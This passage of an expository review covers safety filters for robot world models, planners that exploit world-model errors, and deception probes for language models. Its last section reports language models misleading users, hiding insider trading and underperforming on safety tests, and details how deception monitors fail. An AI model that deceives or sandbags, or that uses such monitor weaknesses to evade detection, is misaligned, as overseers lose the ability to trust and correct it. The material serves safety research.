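LatentSafe reduced failures for the policy that had supplied its training data but increased them for the new one. A likely reason is that the new policy led the arm into states where the world model's predictions were wrong, so the filter intervened too late or chose harmful backup actions. UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more in every row. With the imitation policy, it also left about three runs in ten unfinished, although on the varied blocks that policy left a quarter unfinished even without a filter.

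### Jenga on a real arm

In the Jenga task, the arm has to pull a block from a tower and put it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 recordings, of which 90 ended in failure, and calibrated the threshold on 30 more. They then took 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse and replayed them with each filter. The tower fell in 82 percent of the replays with LatentSafe and in 8 percent with UNISafe. LatentSafe intervened too late even though they had given it a stricter switching threshold to compensate for its inflated safety values.

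The difference is far too large to be chance. But every replay came from a run that had ended in collapse, so the test could not measure how often UNISafe would stop a harmless move. A person steering the arm with UNISafe on could tilt and pull out blocks freely, which suggests that it allows careful play. Seo and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate.

### What the threshold guarantees

UNISafe's calibration limits how often familiar steps count as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar failures score below the threshold, because the calibration data contain no such failures. The 5 percent miss rate was measured in the car task, and another task with the same guarantee could have a much higher rate.

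Even the limit on false alarms is fairly loose. For Jenga, both percentages were 90 instead of 95, so in nine runs out of ten, up to a tenth of the steps may score above the threshold, and each of those steps triggers the backup policy. The limit also holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and runs from a new policy may not. That could be one reason UNISafe left so many runs of the imitation policy unfinished.

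Calibrating on unsafe examples instead bounds the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts. Mootz and colleagues did this for a task with a ball, a maze and a block whose position varies. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded episodes and set the threshold so that the filter would accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions. The filter that used the planner's own latent states accepted 1.8 percent. But it accepted 15 percent of the unsafe actions whose danger came from the block, because its latent states did not contain the block's position. It also refused 30 percent of the safe actions. With a separate encoder trained on the safety labels, the filter accepted 3 percent of the block-related unsafe actions and refused 16 percent of the safe ones.

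Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left extending this to a planner's actions for future work. This method does not help with a kind of collapse that nobody has recorded. In that case, an unfamiliarity score may be the only warning available before the robot acts.

### A slippery patch

Ensemble disagreement shows whether a latent state and an action resemble the training data, but not whether they still lead to the same result. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this in a simulated arena by adding a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. They had trained the world model on 1,500 drives without the patch.

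With UNISafe, the car crossed the patch and hit the obstacle. The ensemble's score stayed below the threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the patch than outside it. All the networks had learned how far a car moves in one step, so they predicted similar distances inside the patch, and those distances were too short. The filter therefore overestimated how much time the car had to turn. Seo and colleagues had warned that the prediction for a familiar step can still be wrong, and that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's own uncertainty.

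The policy had not changed in this test. The world had, and a careful choice of training policy would not have revealed it.

Cao and Bansal also tested ACoFi, a safety filter introduced in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026). After each step, ACoFi uses the new observation to recompute the safety value of the last action. If the first value overstated the action's safety, ACoFi raises the threshold at which the backup policy takes over. Huriot and colleagues argue that UNISafe can be too cautious because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar regions that are safe.

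ACoFi also failed on the slippery patch. Its measure of error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. The original and recomputed values both came from a value function trained on the world model's imagined rollouts, so they could be consistent with each other but wrong about the car.

### Comparing predictions with observations

The method that Cao and Bansal propose measures the world model's error directly. At every step, the model predicts a latent state ẑ_t, and the encoder then computes z_t with the help of the new camera image. The distance between them is the error:

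e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

The filter uses past errors to choose a radius q for the next step. It then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and takes the lowest safety value it finds:

V_worst = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ_{t+1}‖ ≤ q

If the predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like LatentSafe. The prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the slippery patch. The radius grew, the worst value fell below the threshold, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

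To set the radius, Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference, a method introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021. Ordinary conformal calibration fixes a threshold once. The adaptive method changes it after every step, depending on whether the last error was inside the radius. Let α be the share of errors that may fall outside, and let miss_t be 1 if the error at step t was outside and 0 if it was inside. The method keeps a working level α_t and updates it by

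α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t)

The next radius is the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of the past errors. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and the step size λ to 0.05. An error outside the radius lowers the working level by 0.04, which enlarges the next radius, while an error inside raises the level by 0.01, which shrinks it. Four errors inside therefore cancel one outside, so over time about one error in five falls outside.

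After T steps, the share of errors outside the radius differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

This limit holds for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. With these settings it equals 17/T, so for a robot that takes 15 steps per second, it is still about 11 percentage points after ten seconds (150 steps). The limit applies only to the average, so the errors outside the radius could all occur in the second before a crash.

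A very large radius would include latent states that match no possible scene, and the filter would flag danger everywhere. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius, choosing the cap by trajectory-level calibration as in UNISafe, but with prediction errors in place of ensemble scores. The cap weakens the guarantee because some errors may exceed it. For their real robot, the theorem gives a 75 percent chance that the share of errors outside the capped radius is at most 45 percent plus 17/T, which is 56 percent after ten seconds. This limit gives little assurance about the robot's safety, so the main evidence for the method is its trials.

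The latent state can be wrong even when the error is small. In this kind of world model, the encoder computes z_t from both the new image and the prediction ẑ_t, so an encoder that relies heavily on the prediction could make the error look smaller than it is. The comparison also cannot detect anything the images leave out. For the hot wax in Kim and colleagues' work, a model using a colour camera could predict the next latent state well even though neither the prediction nor the observation included the temperature.

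### The globe, the vase and the tomato

In simulation, Cao and Bansal's robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. Under normal conditions, their method had the fewest failures of all the filters and a similar success rate.

They then created a mismatch between the model and its observations by changing the time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 and by delaying the camera images by up to four steps. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled. Its ensemble score kept crossing the threshold, so the backup policy kept taking over, and the arm got stuck in states it could not recover from.

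Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished than it did under normal conditions. It pulled the arm back from the vase, but the task policy had never learned to resume from there. They argue that an unfinished run is less bad than a failure, since the vase is still standing and the robot can try again. By that argument, UNISafe's result also looks better than its success rate suggests. Which filter is preferable depends on how bad a failure is compared with an unfinished run.

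A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 500 recordings, 150 of them failures. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in total.

| Condition | LatentSafe and ACoFi | UNISafe | Cao and Bansal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of throw as in training | Prevented many failures | Prevented many failures | Prevented many failures |
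| Sudden, forceful throw | Prevented few failures | Prevented many failures | Prevented many failures |
| Images delayed by ten steps | Much worse than in training | Much worse than in training | Prevented many failures |

UNISafe's ensemble detected a forceful throw because the action was unfamiliar. When the images were delayed, the latent states and actions still looked familiar. In the delayed-image run that Cao and Bansal examined closely, the ensemble's score stayed below its threshold, although the prediction error was high throughout. Across the runs with delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters.

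The replays could not show UNISafe's main weakness, that the arm can get stuck as it did in simulation, because a replay continues through its recorded actions whatever the filter does. The delays and changed time steps also favor a filter that measures prediction error, since both are designed to produce such errors. Seo and colleagues' Jenga replays instead favor a filter that detects unfamiliar actions.

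### Before the error and after it

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter reacts only after the model has made an error. On the slippery patch, the filter reacted in time because the car still had several steps left before the obstacle. A single unfamiliar push can bring down a Jenga tower, so reacting after the error may be too late. The filter starts each run with the largest allowed radius because it has no errors to learn from yet. After a long stretch of accurate predictions the radius is small, so the filter is least conservative if conditions change suddenly late in a run.

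UNISafe can reject the unfamiliar push in advance, but it also rejects some harmless ones. A robot could use both ensemble disagreement, which is available before an action, and prediction error, which is available after it. Cao and Bansal did not test this combination. Their search for the worst safety value already takes about 40 milliseconds of computing time per step, compared with 18 for LatentSafe, though that fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

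Cao and Bansal also point out that the calibration of the radius cap assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. This assumption may fail when the filter intervenes, because the backup policy makes recovery movements that the calibration runs may not contain. The model's errors during those movements may be larger than the cap allows. Engineers could add runs with interventions to the calibration set, but the new cap would change when the filter intervenes, and therefore which runs they need to calibrate on. Each new plan caused a similar problem in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulation of a car and a pedestrian.

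## Planners and policies optimized against the model

The car in Cao and Bansal's test met the slippery patch because the patch lay on its route. A planner can reach a world model's errors more directly, because it compares many possible actions and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, including some that look good only because the model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists this among the ways a prediction error can lead to an unsafe decision.

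In an early example from 2018, two researchers trained a controller for the video game Doom entirely inside a model of the game learned from 10,000 recordings of random play. The player has to dodge fireballs. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With the model's randomness turned almost off, the controller survived about 2,090 of 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, fewer than a player pressing random buttons. With more randomness, it survived about 920 steps in the model and about 1,090 in the real game. A probe for "a fireball is approaching" could have read the model's imagined latents correctly and still given no warning, because they represented no fireball.

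### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the warehouse robot's planner considers 200 unsafe routes, all of them quicker than the best safe route. The probe misses 1 percent of unsafe routes, and its errors are independent of each other. The chance that it misses at least one of the 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The planner takes the quickest route that the probe classifies as safe, so in 87 percent of such cases it takes an unsafe one. If a policy instead proposed one of the 200 routes at random, that route would pass the same probe 1 percent of the time. To reduce the planner's rate to 5 percent, the engineers would need a probe that misses about one unsafe route in 3,900. Confirming that miss rate with 95 percent confidence would require testing the probe on nearly 12,000 independent unsafe routes without a miss. The density-ratio bound on the new error rate is exact when a policy concentrates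 the robot's time on the probe's errors, as the planner does.

Positive correlation between the errors lowers the 87 percent chance of at least one miss. If the 200 routes form 20 groups of ten near-identical routes, and the probe misses either all ten in a group or none, the chance is 18 percent. If it misses all 200 or none, the chance is 1 percent. The expected number of missed routes is two in every case, so correlation makes it less likely that any route is missed, but the misses come in clusters. A planner that searches in rounds may benefit from clusters, because it draws new candidates around the best ones so far. A cluster is easier to hit than a single route, and it gives the next round more missed routes to choose from.

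*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error shared by all candidates does not change the planner's choice, because the planner only compares them. A safety verdict, however, depends on a fixed threshold. If the probe underestimates every stack's lean by 5 degrees, it still ranks the stacks correctly, but it estimates a 12-degree lean as 7 degrees and calls that stack safe.

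For errors that do vary between candidates, Jia and colleagues estimate how much the planner overrates its choice. If N candidates are about equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chosen one looks better than it is by about

σ√(2 ln N)

This is 3.3σ for 200 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000, the number their standard planner evaluates for each plan. Statisticians call the effect the optimizer's curse. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes that even a model unbiased for every candidate overestimates the one it selects.

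### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in widely used planners. In their Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms and reach the position shown in a goal image. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the latent state after every block of five actions. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, like LeWorldModel's planner, but runs it for 30 rounds. It searches for the plan that minimizes the distance between the predicted final latent and the latent of the goal image.

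After every round, the researchers also ran the current plan in the simulator. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost began to rise after round 11. The success rate peaked at 56 percent in that round, then fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60. After 30 rounds, the plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues call this share the planner's adversarial rate, by analogy with images optimized to fool a classifier. The rate was between 14 and 68 percent in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and 8 percent or less in the other six.

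Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could separate failing plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Wall, none did much better than guessing. The predicted cost scored 0.51, the distance to the nearest training example 0.47, and the best of several other unfamiliarity scores 0.56. The predicted final states of failing plans were about as close to the training data as real images were, so a safety probe reading those states would have received ordinary-looking input.

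The cause on Wall was a fault in the recordings. In the images, the agent moved two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved one. The model learned both, and its error on held-out data looked normal because that data had the same fault. The planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the adversarial rate fell to 5 percent and success rose to 82 percent.

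Not every failed plan exploits the model. In the block-pushing task PushT, Jia and colleagues gave the model a known solution to each of 20 problems the planner had failed to solve. In 17 of them, the model ranked the known solution above all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner's search had missed a plan that the model ranked higher. They found the same in 19 of 25 failures on Wall. This can be consistent with Tian and colleagues' results, because a model may rank a failing plan above a clumsy successful one and still rank the known solution above both.

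Jia and colleagues tested a planner on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. The planner's cost separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when computed from images of what really happened, but only 0.54 when computed from the model's predictions. Someone who tested the cost only on real images would have considered it reliable. Executing the average of 30 recorded action sequences, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the recorded sequences solved at most 87.

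Planners that follow the model's gradient can have the same problem. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), a planner adjusted its actions step by step to lower the predicted distance to the goal. The true distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps but was 23.4 after 90 steps. Over the whole search, the gap between predicted and true distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy compares a plan's actions with the movements the model predicts for them. They train a small network g to look at two consecutive latent states and infer the action that led from one to the other. For a plan of H blocks, they compute the mismatch

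r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

where s(aₜ) is the sum of the five actions in block t. They use the sum because many different sets of five actions lead to the same next state. In TwoRoom, a similar navigation task, the network predicted the sums with an R² of 0.96, while a network trained to predict the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

The planner adds r, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted cost. If a plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states show a small one, r is large and the plan drops in the ranking. The check leaves the world model unchanged and adds at most 3.1 percent to the planning time. In the table below, MPPI is another sampling-based planner and JEPA-WM is another world model.

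| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

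The check helped most where the planner had been exploiting the model, and it seems to have done some harm elsewhere. On Wall, it also led to a higher success rate than a penalty on ensemble disagreement, which reached 61 percent. But the planner optimizes against the check too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 rounds, success on Wall with the check fell from 76 to 65 percent, which suggests that the longer search found plans that satisfied both the model and the check but still failed.

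With replanning, the check made little difference on Wall, where success was 88 percent without it and 89 percent with it. A robot can try again after ending up on the wrong side of a wall, but it can't undo a spill, so the first plan matters more for a safety predicate than these figures suggest. The check also detects only faulty dynamics. If the model predicts the movement correctly but the probe misreads the resulting state, r stays small.

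### Why exploitation is hard to rule out

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a sufficiently good model could prevent the problem altogether. Let J_T(π) be the total reward that policy π collects on average, with later rewards discounted, when the transition model T determines what follows each action. T is the real world and T′ is the learned model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

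J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, π is better in reality, but the learned model ranks π′ higher.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, that is, some policy and every policy reachable by slightly changing its action probabilities. It therefore applies to the set of all policies but not to a list of ten fixed policies. On any set it covers, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in the order of their true values, or all the policies have the same value either under the model or in reality.

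For any policy, the proof compares two directions of change in the action probabilities: the one that raises the real value fastest and the one that raises the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ for some policy, a small change to that policy can raise the predicted value and lower the real one. The policies before and after that change are the exploitable pair. The paper proves that if the directions agree for every policy, both models order all policies identically, which a learned model will hardly ever achieve.

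Restricting the robot to nearly optimal policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for them. A finite list of policies may avoid the problem, but the paper gives no general condition that guarantees this. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions. It shows that an exploitable pair exists, but not how large the loss is or whether a planner would find the pair.

A relaxed definition therefore ignores small disagreements. A pair of models is ε-exploitable only if both gaps, the real one and the predicted one, are larger than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the paper proves that this cannot happen if

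1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The error δ is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any outcome of a single action. For 100 steps and a tolerance of ε = 1, δ must be below one in 10,000 for every state and action.

### When the rare state is a catastrophe

According to the paper, small, rare inversions of this kind are unlikely to pose meaningful safety concerns in practice. That is reasonable if the robot only takes a slightly slower route now and then. But suppose a shortcut through the warehouse earns 0.1 more reward per run than the safe route, barring accidents. In one run out of 1,000, the stack falls on a worker, which reduces the reward by 10,000, and the model predicts that this never happens. The shortcut's predicted reward is then 0.1 higher than the safe route's, but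 its true expected reward is 9.9 lower.

The relaxed definition requires both gaps to exceed the tolerance ε, so it would not count this as exploitation for any ε of 0.1 or more. A model that scores the shortcut only slightly above the alternative can therefore pass, however severe the accident.

A wider range of rewards also shortens the safe horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that the gaps grow in proportion to that range. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an accident has a reward of −10,000, keeping the tolerance at 1 in the original units means dividing ε by about 10,000. For 100 steps, δ must then be below about one in 100 million. Engineers would need about 300 million independent trials of a single action in a single state just to bound the chance of one unseen outcome that tightly.

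An outcome that was rare in the recordings may also become common, as on the loading ramp, because a planner that finds a shortcut will use it whenever it can. The paper's view therefore holds for inversions that do little harm and stay rare after optimization, but a catastrophe that the model fails to predict may meet neither condition.

### Correct rankings and wrong verdicts

Some engineers use world models to compare finished policies before trying them on a robot. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, developed a method for this, now known as WorldGym. The policy acts inside a model that generates video, and a vision-language model, GPT-4o, uses the frames to determine whether the robot completed its task. The researchers compared the results with those from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator.

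WorldGym's world model was trained on data that included runs of a policy called OpenVLA, and its estimates for this policy were too low on all four groups of tasks. When Quevedo and colleagues added random noise to the policy's actions, which took them outside the training data, the estimates became far too high.

| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success estimated by WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
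| OpenVLA, average of four task groups | 67% | 42% |
| With noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

GPT-4o rarely mistook a real failure for a success, so the likely cause is that the world model generated videos of successes that would not have happened. Quevedo and colleagues point out that the method still ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it rated the least noisy of them, which failed nine times out of ten, above the original policy's average. The estimates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so that reversal could be due to chance, but the results do not show that the method can correctly rank familiar policies against unfamiliar ones. A rule that approved policies with an estimated success rate of at least 45 percent would have accepted the least noisy policy and rejected the original, good one.

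Some later world models give better estimates. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight versions of a robot policy in the same order as the simulator did, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. A publicly released video model, fine-tuned for the same tasks, put several versions in the wrong order and underestimated the best one by 18 points. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two policies when they generated video in only two sampling steps to save time.

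Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, explain why rankings can stay accurate despite large errors in the model's scores. If the model underestimates two policies' scores by the same amount, the difference between them is unaffected. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker, and the model's rankings agreed closely with the real ones. But on the walker task, picking the policy the model ranked highest from 32 candidates instead of 8 increased the loss from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalized scale. On the cheetah task, where the ranking was nearly perfect, the same change reduced the loss.

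Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten policies per task further inside the fixed model. This lowered their real returns by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker. Predicted returns did not rise on average, so the decline came without the inflated predictions that an engineer might look for as a sign of exploitation.

### A safety critic that has seen only safe actions

A safety filter's own training can create a similar mismatch. The latent safety filters of the previous section learn their values by trying out a backup policy in the world model. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, point out that the critic, the network that estimates these values, is therefore trained mostly on the backup policy's cautious actions. When the robot is running, the critic has to evaluate the task policy's actions, such as dragging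 a bag across a table, which rarely appeared in its training data.

The problem matters more for the filter they wanted to build. Instead of switching to the backup policy, a control barrier function limits how fast the safety value may fall. The filter looks for the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

where Q is the critic's value, a_safe is the backup policy's action, ε is a small safety margin, and α is a number below 1. It can check 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. This makes the filter an optimizer too, because an unsafe action that the critic overrates may be the closest one to pass.

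Nakamura and colleagues therefore fill half of the critic's training data with runs of a task policy. They also smooth the failure classifier so that its score changes gradually near a failure. When they had the arm drag and lift an open bag of sweets in an unsafe way, a filter trained without this mix of data acted erratically and let sweets spill in 20 percent of trials.

Without a filter, the robot arm spilled in 62 percent of 60 trials under a policy that could choose safe or unsafe grips. None of the tested filters allowed a spill. With the switching filter, the robot got stuck in 62 percent of trials and completed 38 percent, while with the new filter it completed 80 percent. Even if the trials were independent, the true spill rate after no spills in 60 trials could still be almost 5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

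### A planner that did not exploit its barrier

A learned safety check can stay reliable when a planner optimizes against it. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, studied a simulated robot that must reach a series of goals without entering hazards. A network called the barrier estimates the distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state. The planner starts from a sampled plan, approximates the world model as linear near that plan, solves for a better plan nearby, and repeats. Every step of the plan must satisfy the barrier with a margin.

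Younger compared each plan's predicted return with the return the robot then received. The gradient planner was no more over-optimistic than samplers that drew 128 times as many sequences as its own starting search, even though following the model's gradients might be expected to exploit the model more. All the planners overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. They all used a value network trained to favor the better outcomes in the data, which probably accounts for much of the shared optimism.

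The result for the barrier is more relevant to a probe. A violation followed within the planning horizon about once in 2,000 steps when a plan satisfied the barrier with a margin of at least 10 centimetres, and about once in 30 steps when the planner found no such plan. Between a fifth and a quarter of episodes in the main comparison still ended in a violation, but the barrier had usually given a warning. The gradient planner had 12 violations without warning in 720 episodes. The two samplers had 5 and 6 with a small search, and 7 and 13 with a larger one. Selection of errors would produce an increase like this, but the numbers are too small to distinguish it from chance.

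Several features of the task may have protected the barrier. The robot replanned at every step, and its sensors measured distances directly, so the barrier could learn from a numerical value at every moment instead of an occasional "unsafe" label. The recordings also contained many failures. In the harder of the two tasks, only 329 of 3,442 ran to the end without a violation.

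## Deception probes in language models on unfamiliar data

Researchers have tested probes in language models on many more kinds of new data than they have probes in robots. A language model is a policy that chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). For every token, it computes vectors of numbers called activations. A probe takes these as input, much as it would take the latent state of a world model.

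Many of these probes are meant to detect deception, but real examples of it are scarce. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that might lead them to mislead the user. An automated judge compared each model's report with the log of what it had done, and found deception in 25 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, the highest rate, and in none of Claude Opus 5's. The models rarely left out a known problem or described it evasively, so Zhang and colleagues had a model write extra dialogues to train their probes. There are no examples of the most worrying case, a highly capable model lying strategically about its goals, as Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Did you lie?* (2026).

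Engineers therefore stage lies or use lies that someone else wrote. Text that the monitored model generated is called on-policy data, and all other text is off-policy. Training a probe on off-policy text and then using it on the model's own replies creates a policy shift, as with the warehouse probe trained on a script's recordings.

### Two instructions and half a sentence

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the training data are simple factual statements, such as the blue whale being the largest mammal, which the researchers insert as if the model had written them. Each statement appears twice, once with the model instructed to pretend to be an honest person and once with it instructed to pretend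 to be a deceptive one. The probe is a linear classifier that learns to distinguish the two versions using the model's activations.

The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the text the probe reads stops at "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false. Because both versions contain the same words, the probe can only pick up the effect of the instruction.

This probe carried over surprisingly well to scenarios in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it detected at least 96 percent of deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its token scores, so the alarm threshold should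 be based on the averages for harmless replies, but the code based it on the pooled scores of individual tokens in those replies. With the corrected threshold, the same probe detected 73.2 percent of the deceptive replies.

The probe also flagged fiction, role-play and some honest replies. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about a software fault before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. The researchers suspect that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

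### What AUC measures

Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

AUC = P(score of a deceptive reply > score of an honest reply)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC also equals the detection rate averaged over all possible false alarm rates. If D(f) is the share of deceptive replies that the probe detects when its false alarm rate is f, then

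AUC = ∫₀¹ D(f) df

AUC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, so false alarm rates below 1 percent get only a hundredth of the weight. A probe that detected nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would have an AUC of 0.99, but it would be useless to an operator who could tolerate a false alarm rate of only half a percent.

The probe for false claims in *AgentDecept* shows a milder version of this. It had an AUC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained false claims. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless turns, it detected 7 of the 37. At 2 percent it detected 21, and at 5 percent all of them.

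Those false alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark last 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the 1 percent threshold would flag 15 percent of honest runs and the 5 percent threshold would flag 56 percent. The AUC also doesn't depend on how common deception is. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misled the user in about 2 percent of its runs. In 1,000 runs like these, the 5 percent threshold would catch all 20 deceptive ones but also flag about 550 honest ones. Nearly all alarms would be false, which can happen whenever the failure being detected is rare.

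### One probe for every kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to test which design choices matter. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer of the network and the tokens the probe reads. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUC, and no other choice explained more than 3 percent. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0 percent. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. However, a factor's share of variance depends on how widely it is varied, and the study compared dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers.

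They then scored probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies. Some instruction pairs named a specific type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

| Instruction pair | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

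The best universal probe gained 0.032 and the matched probes gained 0.108. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest of it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, but those scores don't show how much accuracy a probe loses when the kind of deception changes.

Luck probably inflates the 0.108 gain, because the researchers picked the winning probe on the same data they used to score it. But luck doesn't explain the whole gain. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. They also generated test data for 16 known types of deception. The matched probe beat the original in 12 of these tests but was among the top three probes in only eight.

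On one dataset, where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the original probe had an AUC of 0.374, meaning it tended to score honest replies higher than lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a more extreme case in a dataset where a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. After each reply, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and used a probe to read the activations at the end of the exchange. A probe trained on other data had an AUC of 0.42 at an early layer and 0.12 at a deeper one. A probe trained on half of this dataset reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half.

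The activations therefore contained the information, and the old probe decoded it incorrectly. Reversing the outputs of the probe with an AUC of 0.12 would raise its AUC to 0.88, but an engineer wouldn't know to do this without labels from the new data.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie probes with access to different numbers of layers in four language models. Access to more layers did not always improve detection of types of lies missing from the training data, although using larger probes did.

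### Directions that survive a change of dataset

A linear probe can fail on unfamiliar data even when the activations still contain the information needed to detect deception. The probe scores activations along one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many directions can separate honest from deceptive replies in the training set, and some of them work only because of quirks in that set.

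Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for directions that still detect deception on unfamiliar data. They trained probes on a small Llama model using role-playing scenarios from the Goldowsky-Dill study, then tested them on three other datasets from that study. The AUC was 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on the other, and 0.606 on the dataset where the model deliberately underperforms.

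They then broke the activations down into principal components and kept the first 100. The first component is the direction along which the training examples vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Probes trained on the new datasets using only these 100 components scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components had kept most of the relevant information.

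A search then picked a subset of components for each new dataset, starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most improved the AUC on that dataset. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data. On average, the search stopped at 8 to 15 components. The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on deliberate underperformance, close to the results of probes trained on those datasets. The role-playing data were therefore good enough for setting the weights once the search had chosen the right components.

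That search needs labels from the new dataset, which engineers usually lack. Yoo and Skapars tried two simpler rules. The first chose the components that the original probe weighted most heavily, and did about as poorly as using all the activations. The second chose the components that a probe trained on the new data weighted most heavily. It worked on one insider-trading dataset but gave an AUC below 0.5 on deliberate underperformance. One possible reason is that a component can separate the classes in both datasets but with opposite signs, so weights from the old data push the score the wrong way.

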